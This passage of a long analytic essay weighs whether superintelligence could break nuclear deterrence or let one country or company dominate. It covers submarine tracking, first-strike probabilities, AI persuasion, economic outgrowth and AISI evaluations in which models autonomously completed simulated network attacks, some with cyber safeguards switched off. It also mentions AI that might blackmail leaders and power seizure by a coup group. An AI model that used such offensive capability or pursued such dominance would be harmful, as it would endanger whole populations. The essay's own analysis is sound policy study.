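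The plan's speed is as doubtful as its cost. Pimpale accepts that even infinitely capable AI would have to wait while people ran experiments and reported the results. If China stayed only about seven months behind the United States, it would have the same quality of AI engineering long before the Americans had finished their interceptors. The plan therefore needs an American AI lead that lasts for years or grows quickly.

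### Hiding and finding

An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean to find submarines. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean distorts it, and modern submarines are much quieter than shipping and other background noise. According to Winter-Levy, submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other underwater.

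Pimpale's satellites would avoid some of these problems. Their radar would look for wakes on the surface, which appear only in certain conditions. Their lasers could detect submarines as deep as 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Pimpale agrees that neither method could track a submarine continuously, so he adds the drones.

Horowitz doubts that underwater drones could find a rival's submarines. The drones are small and carry little power, they would have to stay quiet to avoid detection, and it is hard to send messages through water. Even watching the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines use would take so many sensors that they would require better batteries and smaller electronics, not just better AI. However, Horowitz is discussing AI built for specific tasks, and a superintelligence might design the batteries too. The state that owned it would still have to make the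 drones and deploy them, including in waters that the rival patrols.

Submarines have been easier to find in the past. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy tracked Soviet submarines well, partly because they were noisy and partly because they had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Pimpale says the Americans could track almost all of them, while Winter-Levy says tracking was never good enough for a first strike that would leave the Soviet Union unable to retaliate. Pimpale also describes a secret American study from 1983, which found that the new MX missile might, on generous assumptions, be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. So the United States may have come close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union, but it didn't attempt to.

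A country whose submarines became easier to find could also move them to inland lakes. James Fearon's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) mentions a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai respectively, where no enemy vessel could follow them.

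Mobile launchers are a more promising target for AI. Governments already have more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine, and machine learning is well suited to searching them for a particular kind of truck. Winter-Levy accepts that this could greatly shrink the area an attacker would have to bomb. But Horowitz points out that the truck may have left by the time its location has been sent to a missile and the missile has arrived.

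Defenders also have cheap countermeasures, such as putting netting over roads, driving faster or building decoys. If a country had 100 launchers and 900 indistinguishable decoys, an attacker with 500 warheads, each able to destroy one vehicle, would hit only about half the real launchers. AI that could spot the decoys would be worth hundreds of extra warheads to the attacker.

But AI could also make better fakes. The Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that underwater drones could imitate the signature of a missile submarine, and that AI could insert false images into an enemy's satellite feed. It expects any lead in this contest to be short and hard to judge at the time. Pimpale replies that the side with better AI would counter each new trick faster than its rival could invent another, so the quality of the AI would matter more than the low cost of the tricks. His argument seems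 more likely to hold for electronic deception than for tunnels and netting.

Some precautions work against an opponent of any intelligence. Fearon argues that if a commander tosses coins to choose where to hide the trucks each night, no AI can predict the result without information it has no way to get. It would have to watch all the trucks all the time. Fearon also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from the many sensors this requires may be computationally intractable, even for the best possible computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

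Decoys are a problem for missile defence too. A defender has less than 30 minutes to track and destroy warheads travelling through space at about 20 times the speed of sound, and decoys that look like warheads are much cheaper than interceptors. A perfect missile shield would push rivals towards other ways of delivering bombs. Russia says it is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans by itself, though Horowitz notes that people disagree about whether it exists and how close it is to use. Fearon thinks states might also try smuggling bombs in.

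### How certain could an attacker be?

Suppose a rival has 100 launchers, and an attacker has the same chance *p* of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is $p^{100}$.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.95% | 0.05 | 95% |

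An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher will usually fail to disarm its rival completely. To be 95 per cent confident of destroying them all, it needs to reduce its chance of missing each one to about 1 in 2,000.

Each nuclear weapon that survives an attack could destroy a city. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that even a low probability of one weapon surviving could be enough to deter an attack. By contrast, a writer quoted by Amadori and colleagues describes a decisive advantage as the ability to obliterate a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties".

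A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of a large nuclear arsenal would fall far short of disarming its owner. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and 5 per cent of that is about 78. China has hundreds of missiles, and if it had 300, 15 would survive. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview, concludes that either Russia or China could still inflict vast damage on the United States after such a strike.

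Arsenals may also grow. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, Russia and China are all seeking to upgrade their nuclear forces, including by deploying more strategic weapons. With 300 launchers instead of 100, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.98 per cent against each one to have the same 95 per cent confidence of succeeding against all of them.

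Missile defence greatly improves the attacker's odds, which is why Pimpale says it makes the scheme viable. Suppose an attacker destroys 99 per cent of launchers and its defences stop 95 per cent of the surviving missiles. Each launcher has a one in 2,000 chance of getting a missile through, which gives the attacker its 95 per cent confidence.

However, that result assumes each launcher carries one missile with one warhead, and submarines carry far more. If one submarine escaped with 200 warheads and the defence had to stop each one separately, a 95 per cent success rate would still let ten through.

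The other big assumption is that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. In a real attack, launchers might survive or be destroyed together, because the same satellites, software and intelligence would guide all the strikes. In the extreme case, a single piece of software finds either all 100 launchers or none. If it works 99 per cent of the time, the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of complete success, instead of 37 per cent. But in the remaining 1 per cent of cases, all 100 launchers survive, not just one or two.

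Correlation can help an attacker, but it also makes hidden mistakes more important. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival has a trick the attacker doesn't know about, good enough to save at least one launcher. Then the attacker's chance of complete success can't be higher than 95 per cent, however accurate its missiles are. If the rest of the plan is 95 per cent reliable, the chance drops to about 90 per cent. The attacker can reduce the risk of an unknown trick only by learning more about the rival.

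Defenders can exploit this by keeping weapons in silos, on trucks and on submarines, since a different mistake by the attacker would save each kind. Winter-Levy notes that command networks also use different software and radio frequencies so that one attack can't disable them all. If an attacker had to disarm a country and its ally at once, with an independent 95 per cent chance against each, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of disarming both.

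### Would a leader take the chance?

Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. An air force can practise bombing a dummy silo, but it can't practise finding and destroying every enemy submarine at once. Malware is also hard to test, because trying it on a rival's nuclear command network could look like the start of a war. Winter-Levy points out that a simulation of that network would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of it, and governments keep the details of these networks very secret.

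Fearon argues that even the probability of a disarming attack succeeding would be unknowable, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an event with no precedent and no test data. AI might produce better simulations, but it would be hard to tell whether they were better or badly misleading. The attacker might also wonder whether its computers had been hacked by its rival.

Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She doubts that he would accept this without question, or that he would launch hundreds of nuclear weapons because of it if he did. Moral and political restraints might also hold leaders back, as Winter-Levy thinks they did after 1945.

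In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, distrusted it and correctly reported a malfunction. But Horowitz warns that people also tend to trust machines too much, especially when a technology is new and expectations are high. Kimball thinks leaders under stress are particularly prone to this. A superintelligence might already have years of correct predictions behind it, so a president might believe its report on the rival's submarines. A leader who wrongly believed in a perfect strike could start a nuclear war without being able to win it, which is a weakness in the argument from distrust.

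Nor would a leader need complete certainty for an attack to look worthwhile. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for the smallest gain that would justify a first strike:

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Here π is the probability of disarming the rival, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is a fixed cost of acting. If we ignore I, the gain would have to be 1.7 times the damage at a 37 per cent chance of success, but only one nineteenth of the damage at a 95 per cent chance.

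This formula implies that a cold-blooded leader who valued world domination enough might strike with quite imperfect odds. But it assumes that leaders weigh gains and losses as if they could repeat the gamble many times. Because a state can risk its cities only once, most leaders would probably want better odds than the formula requires. The formula also treats π as known, and Fearon denies that it is.

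Strategists disagree about how useful it would be to destroy only part of a rival's arsenal. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the other 10 per cent would devastate the United States anyway. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If the second view is right, AI could matter well before it made a fully disarming first strike possible. A president who expected to lose two cities would still face a terrible choice, but his threats would be more believable than those of a president who expected to lose 20.

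### A breakthrough too fast for countermeasures

Almost all the reassuring arguments assume that the rival has time to react. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage and how quickly the threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes much faster than the states adapt, a previously safe arsenal may be vulnerable for a time.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* illustrates the danger of a large technological lead by imagining that the United States had built a working intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The United States would have been tempted to strike before the Soviets could disperse their weapons. Military technology has so far advanced slowly enough for rivals to protect themselves, but a superintelligence that automated military research might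 put its owner years, decades or even centuries ahead.

Pimpale and his critics agree that such a leap would be the hardest case for deterrence. Lalwani says that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus" on nuclear deterrence, although she and Winter-Levy think deterrence will probably last. They expect some delays even after a fast takeoff, because a military has to test a new capability, change its plans and persuade its leaders to use it. Those steps might take much longer than inventing the capability.

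The most worrying breakthrough might be one that needed no new equipment. Winter-Levy points out that a government could suddenly become much better at interpreting the satellite images and signals it already collects. Its rivals might not know, and so would have no reason to send more submarines to sea. A fleet of underwater drones or a shield of interceptors would take time to build and would be visible during construction.

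But an attacker that relied on software alone wouldn't have the missile shield that makes Pimpale's plan work. It would have only today's missiles and few interceptors, so its strike would have to be almost perfect. It would also need useful data on submarines in the open ocean, and no software can extract a signal that the sensors never recorded. So although software alone is the fastest route to a disarming strike, it leaves the least room for error. If a rival feared such a strike, it could keep more submarines at sea and more missile trucks on the road at all times, though this would cost more and raise the risk of accidents.

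This reasoning covers only methods that people can already imagine. A superintelligence might find others, and nobody can calculate the chance that an unknown weapon works. Fearon objects that if we assume a superintelligence can do anything the laws of physics allow, the possible threats are endless and there is no way to plan for them. He prefers to ask what it would struggle to do. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but he isn't sure nuclear weapons would be among the country's five biggest problems in such a world.

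## Could superintelligence win wars and coerce rivals by other means?

A state with superintelligence might leave its rival's nuclear weapons alone and instead attack the rival's computers, defeat its conventional forces, or sway its voters and leaders. The rival's nuclear weapons would still limit how far the state could go. Fearon argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that even a massive lead in wealth and conventional arms would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed peer.

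But great powers also quarrel over matters that don't threaten their survival. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) points out that nuclear weapons on both sides don't guarantee peace in such disputes. A state that could win nearly all of them could coerce its rivals on most matters, though it couldn't dictate everything.

To coerce a rival, a state needs a threat it can reveal. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* separates public capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, which still work once rivals know about them, from covert ones, which rivals could neutralise if they knew. A state that finds a secret flaw in a rival's software, for example, can exploit it but can't easily use it as a threat.

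### Cyberattack

Cyberattack needs less physical production than any other route, since the attacker mostly needs chips and electricity. In his testimony *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND asked American senators to imagine an AI company that could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers on demand. He described a "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave a rival unable to retaliate by cyberattack, though the rival would still have its missiles.

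The best public evidence of what AI can do comes from AISI's simulated networks. The model gets a goal and works without human help.

| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: a weakly defended company, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of the same model, May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: an industrial control system, 7 steps | The same newer version, May | 3 of 10 |
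| Zero Energy: a better-defended company | GPT-6 Astra, reported in December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, reported in December | 12 of 12 |

The April result comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the May results from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts for Zero Energy, which exclude one run that an infrastructure fault cut short.

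Zero Energy is the most impressive of these results because the models had to find their own way in. AISI had not planted one, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only months earlier, failed every time.

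GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, attempting similar attacks on 10,000 networks would cost about $1.7 million, less than many individual missiles cost.

However, the network was small, lacked some common protections and had no human defenders or real users. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Twelve runs is a small sample, since a model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all twelve. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models did things it had never seen before.

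None of this measures how much damage an attack does or how long the damage lasts, which would matter most in a war. A government under attack can disconnect its systems, restore backups and switch to cruder methods. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. According to Engadget, the attack on the British ministry disabled some online benefits services for days, which is serious but far less than it would take to force a country to surrender.

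Weisiger notes that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but still didn't disable Ukrainian society. He adds that even a very capable AI has no reliable way into a computer that isn't connected to a network. Attackers have got into such computers before, including with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and is thought to have travelled on USB sticks. But that takes human help, which an attacker couldn't count on for thousands of targets at once.

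AI companies restrict these abilities. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that Anthropic held Mythos back from general release. AISI had to test the two Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Such limits obstruct criminals and foreign governments more than the government of the company's own country, which might get the unrestricted version. The limits may not preserve that government's advantage for long, though. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to have similar abilities during 2027.

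### Drones and the factories behind them

Weisiger thinks advanced AI could direct swarms of drones that overwhelm local defences, and could watch a battlefield so closely that an enemy couldn't hide. Armies that hadn't prepared for such weapons would be at an even greater disadvantage than Iraq's was against the United States.

A well-prepared enemy would be much harder to beat. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with radio jamming and simple netting. Weisiger expects any weapon that gives one side a large advantage to become the other side's main target. An army would then constantly have to replace its best equipment, and it could fight only as fast as its factories could resupply it.

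An old model of combat shows how hard it is to make up for small numbers with better weapons. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed during the First World War that when every unit can fire at every enemy unit, a force's strength is

$$S = qN^2$$

where N is the number of units and q is how effective each one is. If a rival has three times as many drones, yours must each be nine times as effective to match them. If units can only fight one against one, they need to be three times as effective. Real battles follow neither rule exactly, but a country with better AI and few factories could still lose to one with worse AI and many. Superintelligence would therefore help far more if it could also multiply the factories.

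Drones also can't rely on a superintelligence in a distant data centre. The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, reported in 2026 that most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly cut. A drone would then have to use whatever AI it could carry. The superintelligence might design the drones and plan the campaign, but smaller models would control the drones in much of the fighting.

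The same technology would help defenders. Weisiger expects well-supplied defensive positions to become even harder to attack, which would make it easier to keep territory than to take it.

### Weapons nobody has built

Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd use the term "wonder weapon" for a new capability that suddenly gives its first owner a decisive advantage. Their main example is the cyber strike described above, but the term could also cover a weapon based on science that doesn't exist yet.

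Pimpale thinks an early superintelligence would probably develop weapons we can already imagine before developing stranger ones. He notes that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. But we can't judge from one famous success how many inventions people failed to foresee. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) lists several that came as surprises, including CRISPR gene editing and a way for quantum computers to break codes.

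AI would have the greatest advantage on problems where testing an idea costs almost nothing. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, give the example of breaking codes by factoring large numbers. They estimate that a team of human experts might spend a million dollars on one promising idea, while AI could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At those prices, AI would be the better buy even if each of its ideas were a million times less likely to work. Using a new code-breaking method would also not require building a factory.

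Most weapons are different, because someone has to build and test them. Generous and colleagues describe AI finding nearly 400,000 stable new materials, which would have taken about 160 years at the earlier rate of 2,500 a year. But most of these materials are only predicted to be stable, and engineers still need to make one before using it in a tank or missile. Pimpale adds that a new weapon may fail in the field or fit badly with the forces that use it.

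Generous and colleagues at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They warned against taking comfort from this, since any country that had made such a breakthrough would keep it secret.

### Better plans and fewer secrets

A superintelligence might win wars with existing weapons by planning better, but Weisiger doubts that the victories would be easy, because armies learn to be unpredictable. He gives the example of Germany's plan to conquer France in 1940, which was brilliant but could have ended with the German army surrounded if the French and British had reacted faster. Even if an AI found the best plan available, that plan could still fail.

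Whether he is right depends on how much war resembles a guessing game rather than chess. No opponent can outguess Fearon's commander, who tosses coins to decide where to hide missile trucks. But a chess player who moves at random will lose to any competent opponent, and moving and supplying an army over several months is more like chess.

Pruet and colleagues emphasise the ways war resembles chess. They describe traps in which a move looks good until many decisions later, so a side that can plan further ahead could set traps its opponent can't see. But war is much less predictable than chess. A planner that predicts each of 30 steps correctly 95 per cent of the time will get all 30 right only about 21 per cent of the time. It can revise the plan as events unfold, but its opponent can adapt too.

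AI might be more useful for discovering secrets. Pruet and colleagues suggest that it could infer what happened in a closed meeting from people's known habits, or independently rediscover a rival's secret science. A government that knew exactly which demands its rival would fight over could press for everything short of them in every negotiation. The rival could respond by feeding that government false information, or by leaving some decisions to chance.

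### Persuasion

Persuasion also needs very little physical production, and would be attractive against a nuclear-armed rival because it destroys nothing. If a state could use persuasion to change the rival's government or break up its alliances, it might not need to fight.

Generous and colleagues cite a controversial Swiss study in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15 per cent of the time, much more often than people did. They note that this is more than the shift needed to decide some elections. But the Swiss researchers posted the AI's arguments on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. Voters who haven't asked for this may be harder to persuade, and someone whose opinion changes in a debate may not vote differently months later.

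Weisiger argues that no message, however well worded, could make soldiers, citizens or leaders act against their core interests. If people suspected that a message was enemy propaganda, they might resist more strongly. He is probably right that nobody could talk an army into surrendering, but a small shift in a close election might be enough to bring in a government that abandons an ally. Authoritarian states that tightly control their media would be harder to influence this way, so they might gain more from the method than democracies would.

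### How quickly could armed forces use it?

Armed forces often take years to make good use of a new technology. According to The Cipher Brief, this makes a lead of a few months in AI models almost meaningless militarily. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared the problem to serving a feast to someone whose jaw is wired shut.

Mitre told the senators that, historically, being able to adopt a technology has mattered more than inventing it. He cited Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, whose adoption-capacity theory predicts that an innovation will spread more slowly the more money it costs and the more an organisation has to change to use it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but the American and Japanese navies made much better use of carriers in the Second World War.

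Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the United States overtook its rivals in the late 19th and early 20th centuries by spreading machine-making skills widely, even though Germany led in sciences such as chemistry. By this standard, the United States is weaker in AI than its models suggest. The Cipher Brief cites Stanford's AI Index, which ranks the United States 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28 per cent, against 61 per cent in Singapore. These are civilian figures, so they are only a rough guide to adoption by the US armed forces.

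Ding argues that technologies spread slowly partly because countries have to train enough people to use them. A superintelligence could supply much of that skill itself, as well as write software, redesign training and connect old systems to new ones. But it couldn't give itself the legal authority to fire weapons, or make generals trust it.

Suppose adopting a new weapon takes ten years: six for design, software and planning, and four for construction, testing and political decisions. If AI did the first part ten times faster, the whole process would take 4.6 years. Even if AI did that part instantly, it would take four. Some real delays are much longer. Generous and colleagues report that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

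A government could avoid some of the delay by creating new units that AI runs from the start, instead of retraining old ones. But it would have to give the AI a lot of control before having much reason to trust it. Cyber operations could change fastest, because they need few new machines and few soldiers.

### The conquistadors and the American nuclear monopoly

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), suggest that the only country with superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. They had steel, guns and horses, which the Aztecs lacked, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521.

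But technology was only part of why Cortés won. Tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies fought beside him, and smallpox killed a large part of the population. Even so, in 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. A superintelligence might be very good at finding allies, and the conquest shows that a small force with allies can destroy a much larger state if that state doesn't understand the force in time.

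The comparison is much weaker for a nuclear-armed rival, because the Aztecs had no way to harm Spain. Modern rivals also spy on each other and copy each other's weapons. Even Spain's advantage shrank when its opponents had time to learn. The Mapuche of southern Chile, for example, took up horses and kept most of their land for centuries.

The other comparison, the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, points the opposite way. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Pimpale writes that some senior American officers wanted a preventive war, but that the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. In the 1950s, when the Soviet Union had bombs but little ability to deliver them to America, President Eisenhower objected that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

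This is good evidence that having a terrible weapon first doesn't make others obey. Weisiger adds that nuclear powers have often struggled in wars against countries without nuclear weapons. But the American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army might have responded to an attack by overrunning western Europe. Unlike the bomb, a superintelligence could also keep inventing new weapons.

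Above all, the bomb was too destructive for most disputes. Nobody believed that the United States would destroy Moscow over a trade agreement, so it couldn't use the bomb to get one. A superintelligence could give leaders many smaller threats, such as disrupting a port or exposing a minister's secrets. These would be easier to carry out, and rivals would have more reason to believe them.

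## Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country that produced nearly all of the world's output might dominate other countries without attacking any of them. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and economic growth, explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both keep growing at that rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson thinks AGI could change this pattern, allowing a country with a modest lead to keep pulling ahead until it produced more than 99 per cent of the world's output.

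Even outgrowing the rest of the world might not overcome nuclear deterrence. In an exchange that Davidson published, Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either. Growth might eventually pay for a way to disarm nuclear rivals, but the country would still have to disarm them.

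### Growth that feeds on itself

Today a country can invest its output in more machines but not in more workers, and each extra machine adds less without more workers to run it. Davidson assumes that AGI and robots together could do both physical and mental work. A country could then invest in labour too, by spending its output on more chips and robots, which would produce more output.

If machines and labour both double, output should roughly double, so this loop alone gives fast but steady growth. Growth accelerates if technology also improves, for example because a larger economy can run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues add that a richer economy can buy more computing power for AI and generates more data to train it on.

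In a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek find that machines that can copy themselves would dramatically raise the growth rate, whereas automating research alone might not.

Davidson illustrates accelerating growth with this equation:

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

Y(t) is a country's output at time t, Y₀ is its initial output, and the constant k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. This has some historical basis. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the growth rate was roughly proportional to the number of people alive.

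Suppose k is 0.001 and two economies start at 25 and 18. At first, the larger one grows at 2.5 per cent per period and the smaller one at 1.8 per cent.

| Periods | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 18 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 50 | 28 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 100 | 39 | 2.6 |
| 35 | 200 | 49 | 4.1 |
| 39 | 1,000 | 60 | 17 |

The smaller economy follows exactly the same path as the larger one, about 16 periods later. The delay stays constant, but it gives the larger economy a growing advantage as growth speeds up, just as a four-month lead in AI is a bigger advantage when progress is faster.

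This is a property of the equation, not a forecast. The larger economy's output becomes infinite at period 40, which is impossible, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. Ord's argument about generation times also applies, since a factory needs some minimum time to build the next one.

Davidson's case doesn't require infinite growth, though. He calculates that an economy 50 per cent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead if both are growing at 3 per cent a year. If both economies later doubled every two years and the rival stayed 14 years behind, the leader would be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. He thinks technology at its limits might allow output to double within weeks.

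### Why the winner needs half the world's output

The two economies in the table don't trade, but real countries do, and countries that trade freely grow more like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while all the other countries traded with each other, it would be an economy of 25 alongside one of 75. Under the same equation, the rest of the world would reach 3,000 after 13 periods and the United States only 37, so the American share would fall to about 1 per cent. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others.

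He thinks the leader in AI might come to produce more than the rest of the world combined. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. The American economy is now a third as large as the rest of the world's combined. If it made a similar gain, growing eightfold relative to the rest, the ratio would become 8 to 3, and the United States would produce a little over 70 per cent of world output. The same gain would give China about two thirds.

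The comparison with Britain is weak evidence. Britain's rise took 400 years and began long before the Industrial Revolution, and at the end of it other countries still produced 92 per cent of the world's output. The estimate shows that one country could conceivably produce most of the world's output, but it gives little reason to expect this.

A bloc of countries might already produce more than half of the world's output. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5 per cent. But that is only 2 per cent more than everyone else produces, a lead of about eight months at today's growth rates. For that lead to make the bloc's economy 128 times as large as the rest, output would have to double about every five weeks. The bloc would also lose its majority if Australia, its smallest member, stayed out.

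The members of a bloc would have reason to worry about each other, too. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal wealth, of whom 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who saw this coming might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, or that its members might use AI to make promises they couldn't break. Some might take the risk anyway. If a single country outgrew the rest, its government could stop any part of it from breaking away.

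His reply works well for a single country but less well for the bloc above. The United States produces almost half of the bloc's output. With only Australia, it would have about 52 per cent, enough to outgrow Europe, Japan and Canada next. Those allies would depend heavily on American goodwill.

Foreign supply chains are another problem. No country can make advanced computer chips by itself. The machines that print the finest patterns on them, for example, come from one Dutch company, ASML. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its output then doubled every year, it could make up the loss in about 19 months. It could also cut its ties gradually, or threaten to stop trading unless it got a deal that preserved its lead.

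This assumes that every economy shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose the leader produces 60 per cent of world output and its economy shrinks to a third of its former size, while the others, who can still trade among themselves, shrink only to two thirds. The leader's share drops to 43 per cent, and the same argument now favours the others.

### How fast would machines spread?

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. A follower can copy what the leader had to discover, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for long periods. A government might keep its best AI models locked in data centres, but to earn money from robots and chips, companies have to ship them to customers, who can take them apart.

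Not every country could copy the leader. The economist Benjamin Jones notes that most people live in countries that haven't managed to deploy technologies the richest countries already have, and that consume 5 to 20, or even 100, times less. But the leader's most capable rivals are much better at copying than the average country.

The Forethought essay also explains why American companies would spread the technology themselves. Artificial brainpower is most valuable when it has workers, factories and raw materials to direct, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers. German workers would follow the AI's instructions to build advanced robots in German factories, where those robots would then build the next generation. The German government could tax the output, even if American companies took much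 of the profit.

Each of these deals makes both companies richer, but the rest of the world also learns from it how to make the new machines. To keep its lead, the American government would have to ban sales its own companies want to make, and Chinese companies might then take the customers. Davidson concludes that the United States or China could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip export controls to hold back authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also attempt this.

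Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, disagreed in the comments on the essay. He argued that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If a country with superintelligence was progressing 100 times faster than normal, human engineers elsewhere might take months to copy one of its products, and by then it would be obsolete. Human spies would not help much either. Kokotajlo thought that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow everyone else if it had a six-month lead in superintelligence and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

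Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too. If AI makes it 100 times faster to design a machine from scratch, it should also speed up copying one, which starts with a finished example. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining followers with much worse AI or none. Davidson then agreed that with a lead of that kind, Germany might well be too slow to catch up using Chinese AI.

Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagree about whether followers could catch up. Davidson expects improvements in AI software to run out at some point, after which followers would soon have equally good AI. If robots and factories still had years of rapid growth ahead, the followers could then catch up. Kokotajlo expects the industrial boom to overlap with the AI boom, so by the time followers had equally good AI, the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful industry.

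Kokotajlo's small-country example needs very favourable conditions. He withdrew a version in which Israel had 5 per cent of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, because he thought the Americans would catch up quickly. He called the version he kept an "unlikely setup". His argument is more persuasive for a superpower, which would start with far more factories and be much harder to blockade.

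### Could a company do it alone?

A company could refuse deals that help its rivals more easily than a country could, because one management makes all its decisions. Davidson supposes that a company has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and uses it to build physical industry before anyone else catches up. The company couldn't get most of the world's productive physical capital just by buying it. He estimates that this capital is worth about $400 trillion, four times annual world output, so even $1 trillion a year of purchases would be far too little.

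To outgrow the rest of the world, the company would need factories and robots that build more of themselves. Starting from $1 trillion of capital, nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world has now. If its monopoly lasted nine months, its capital would have to double every month.

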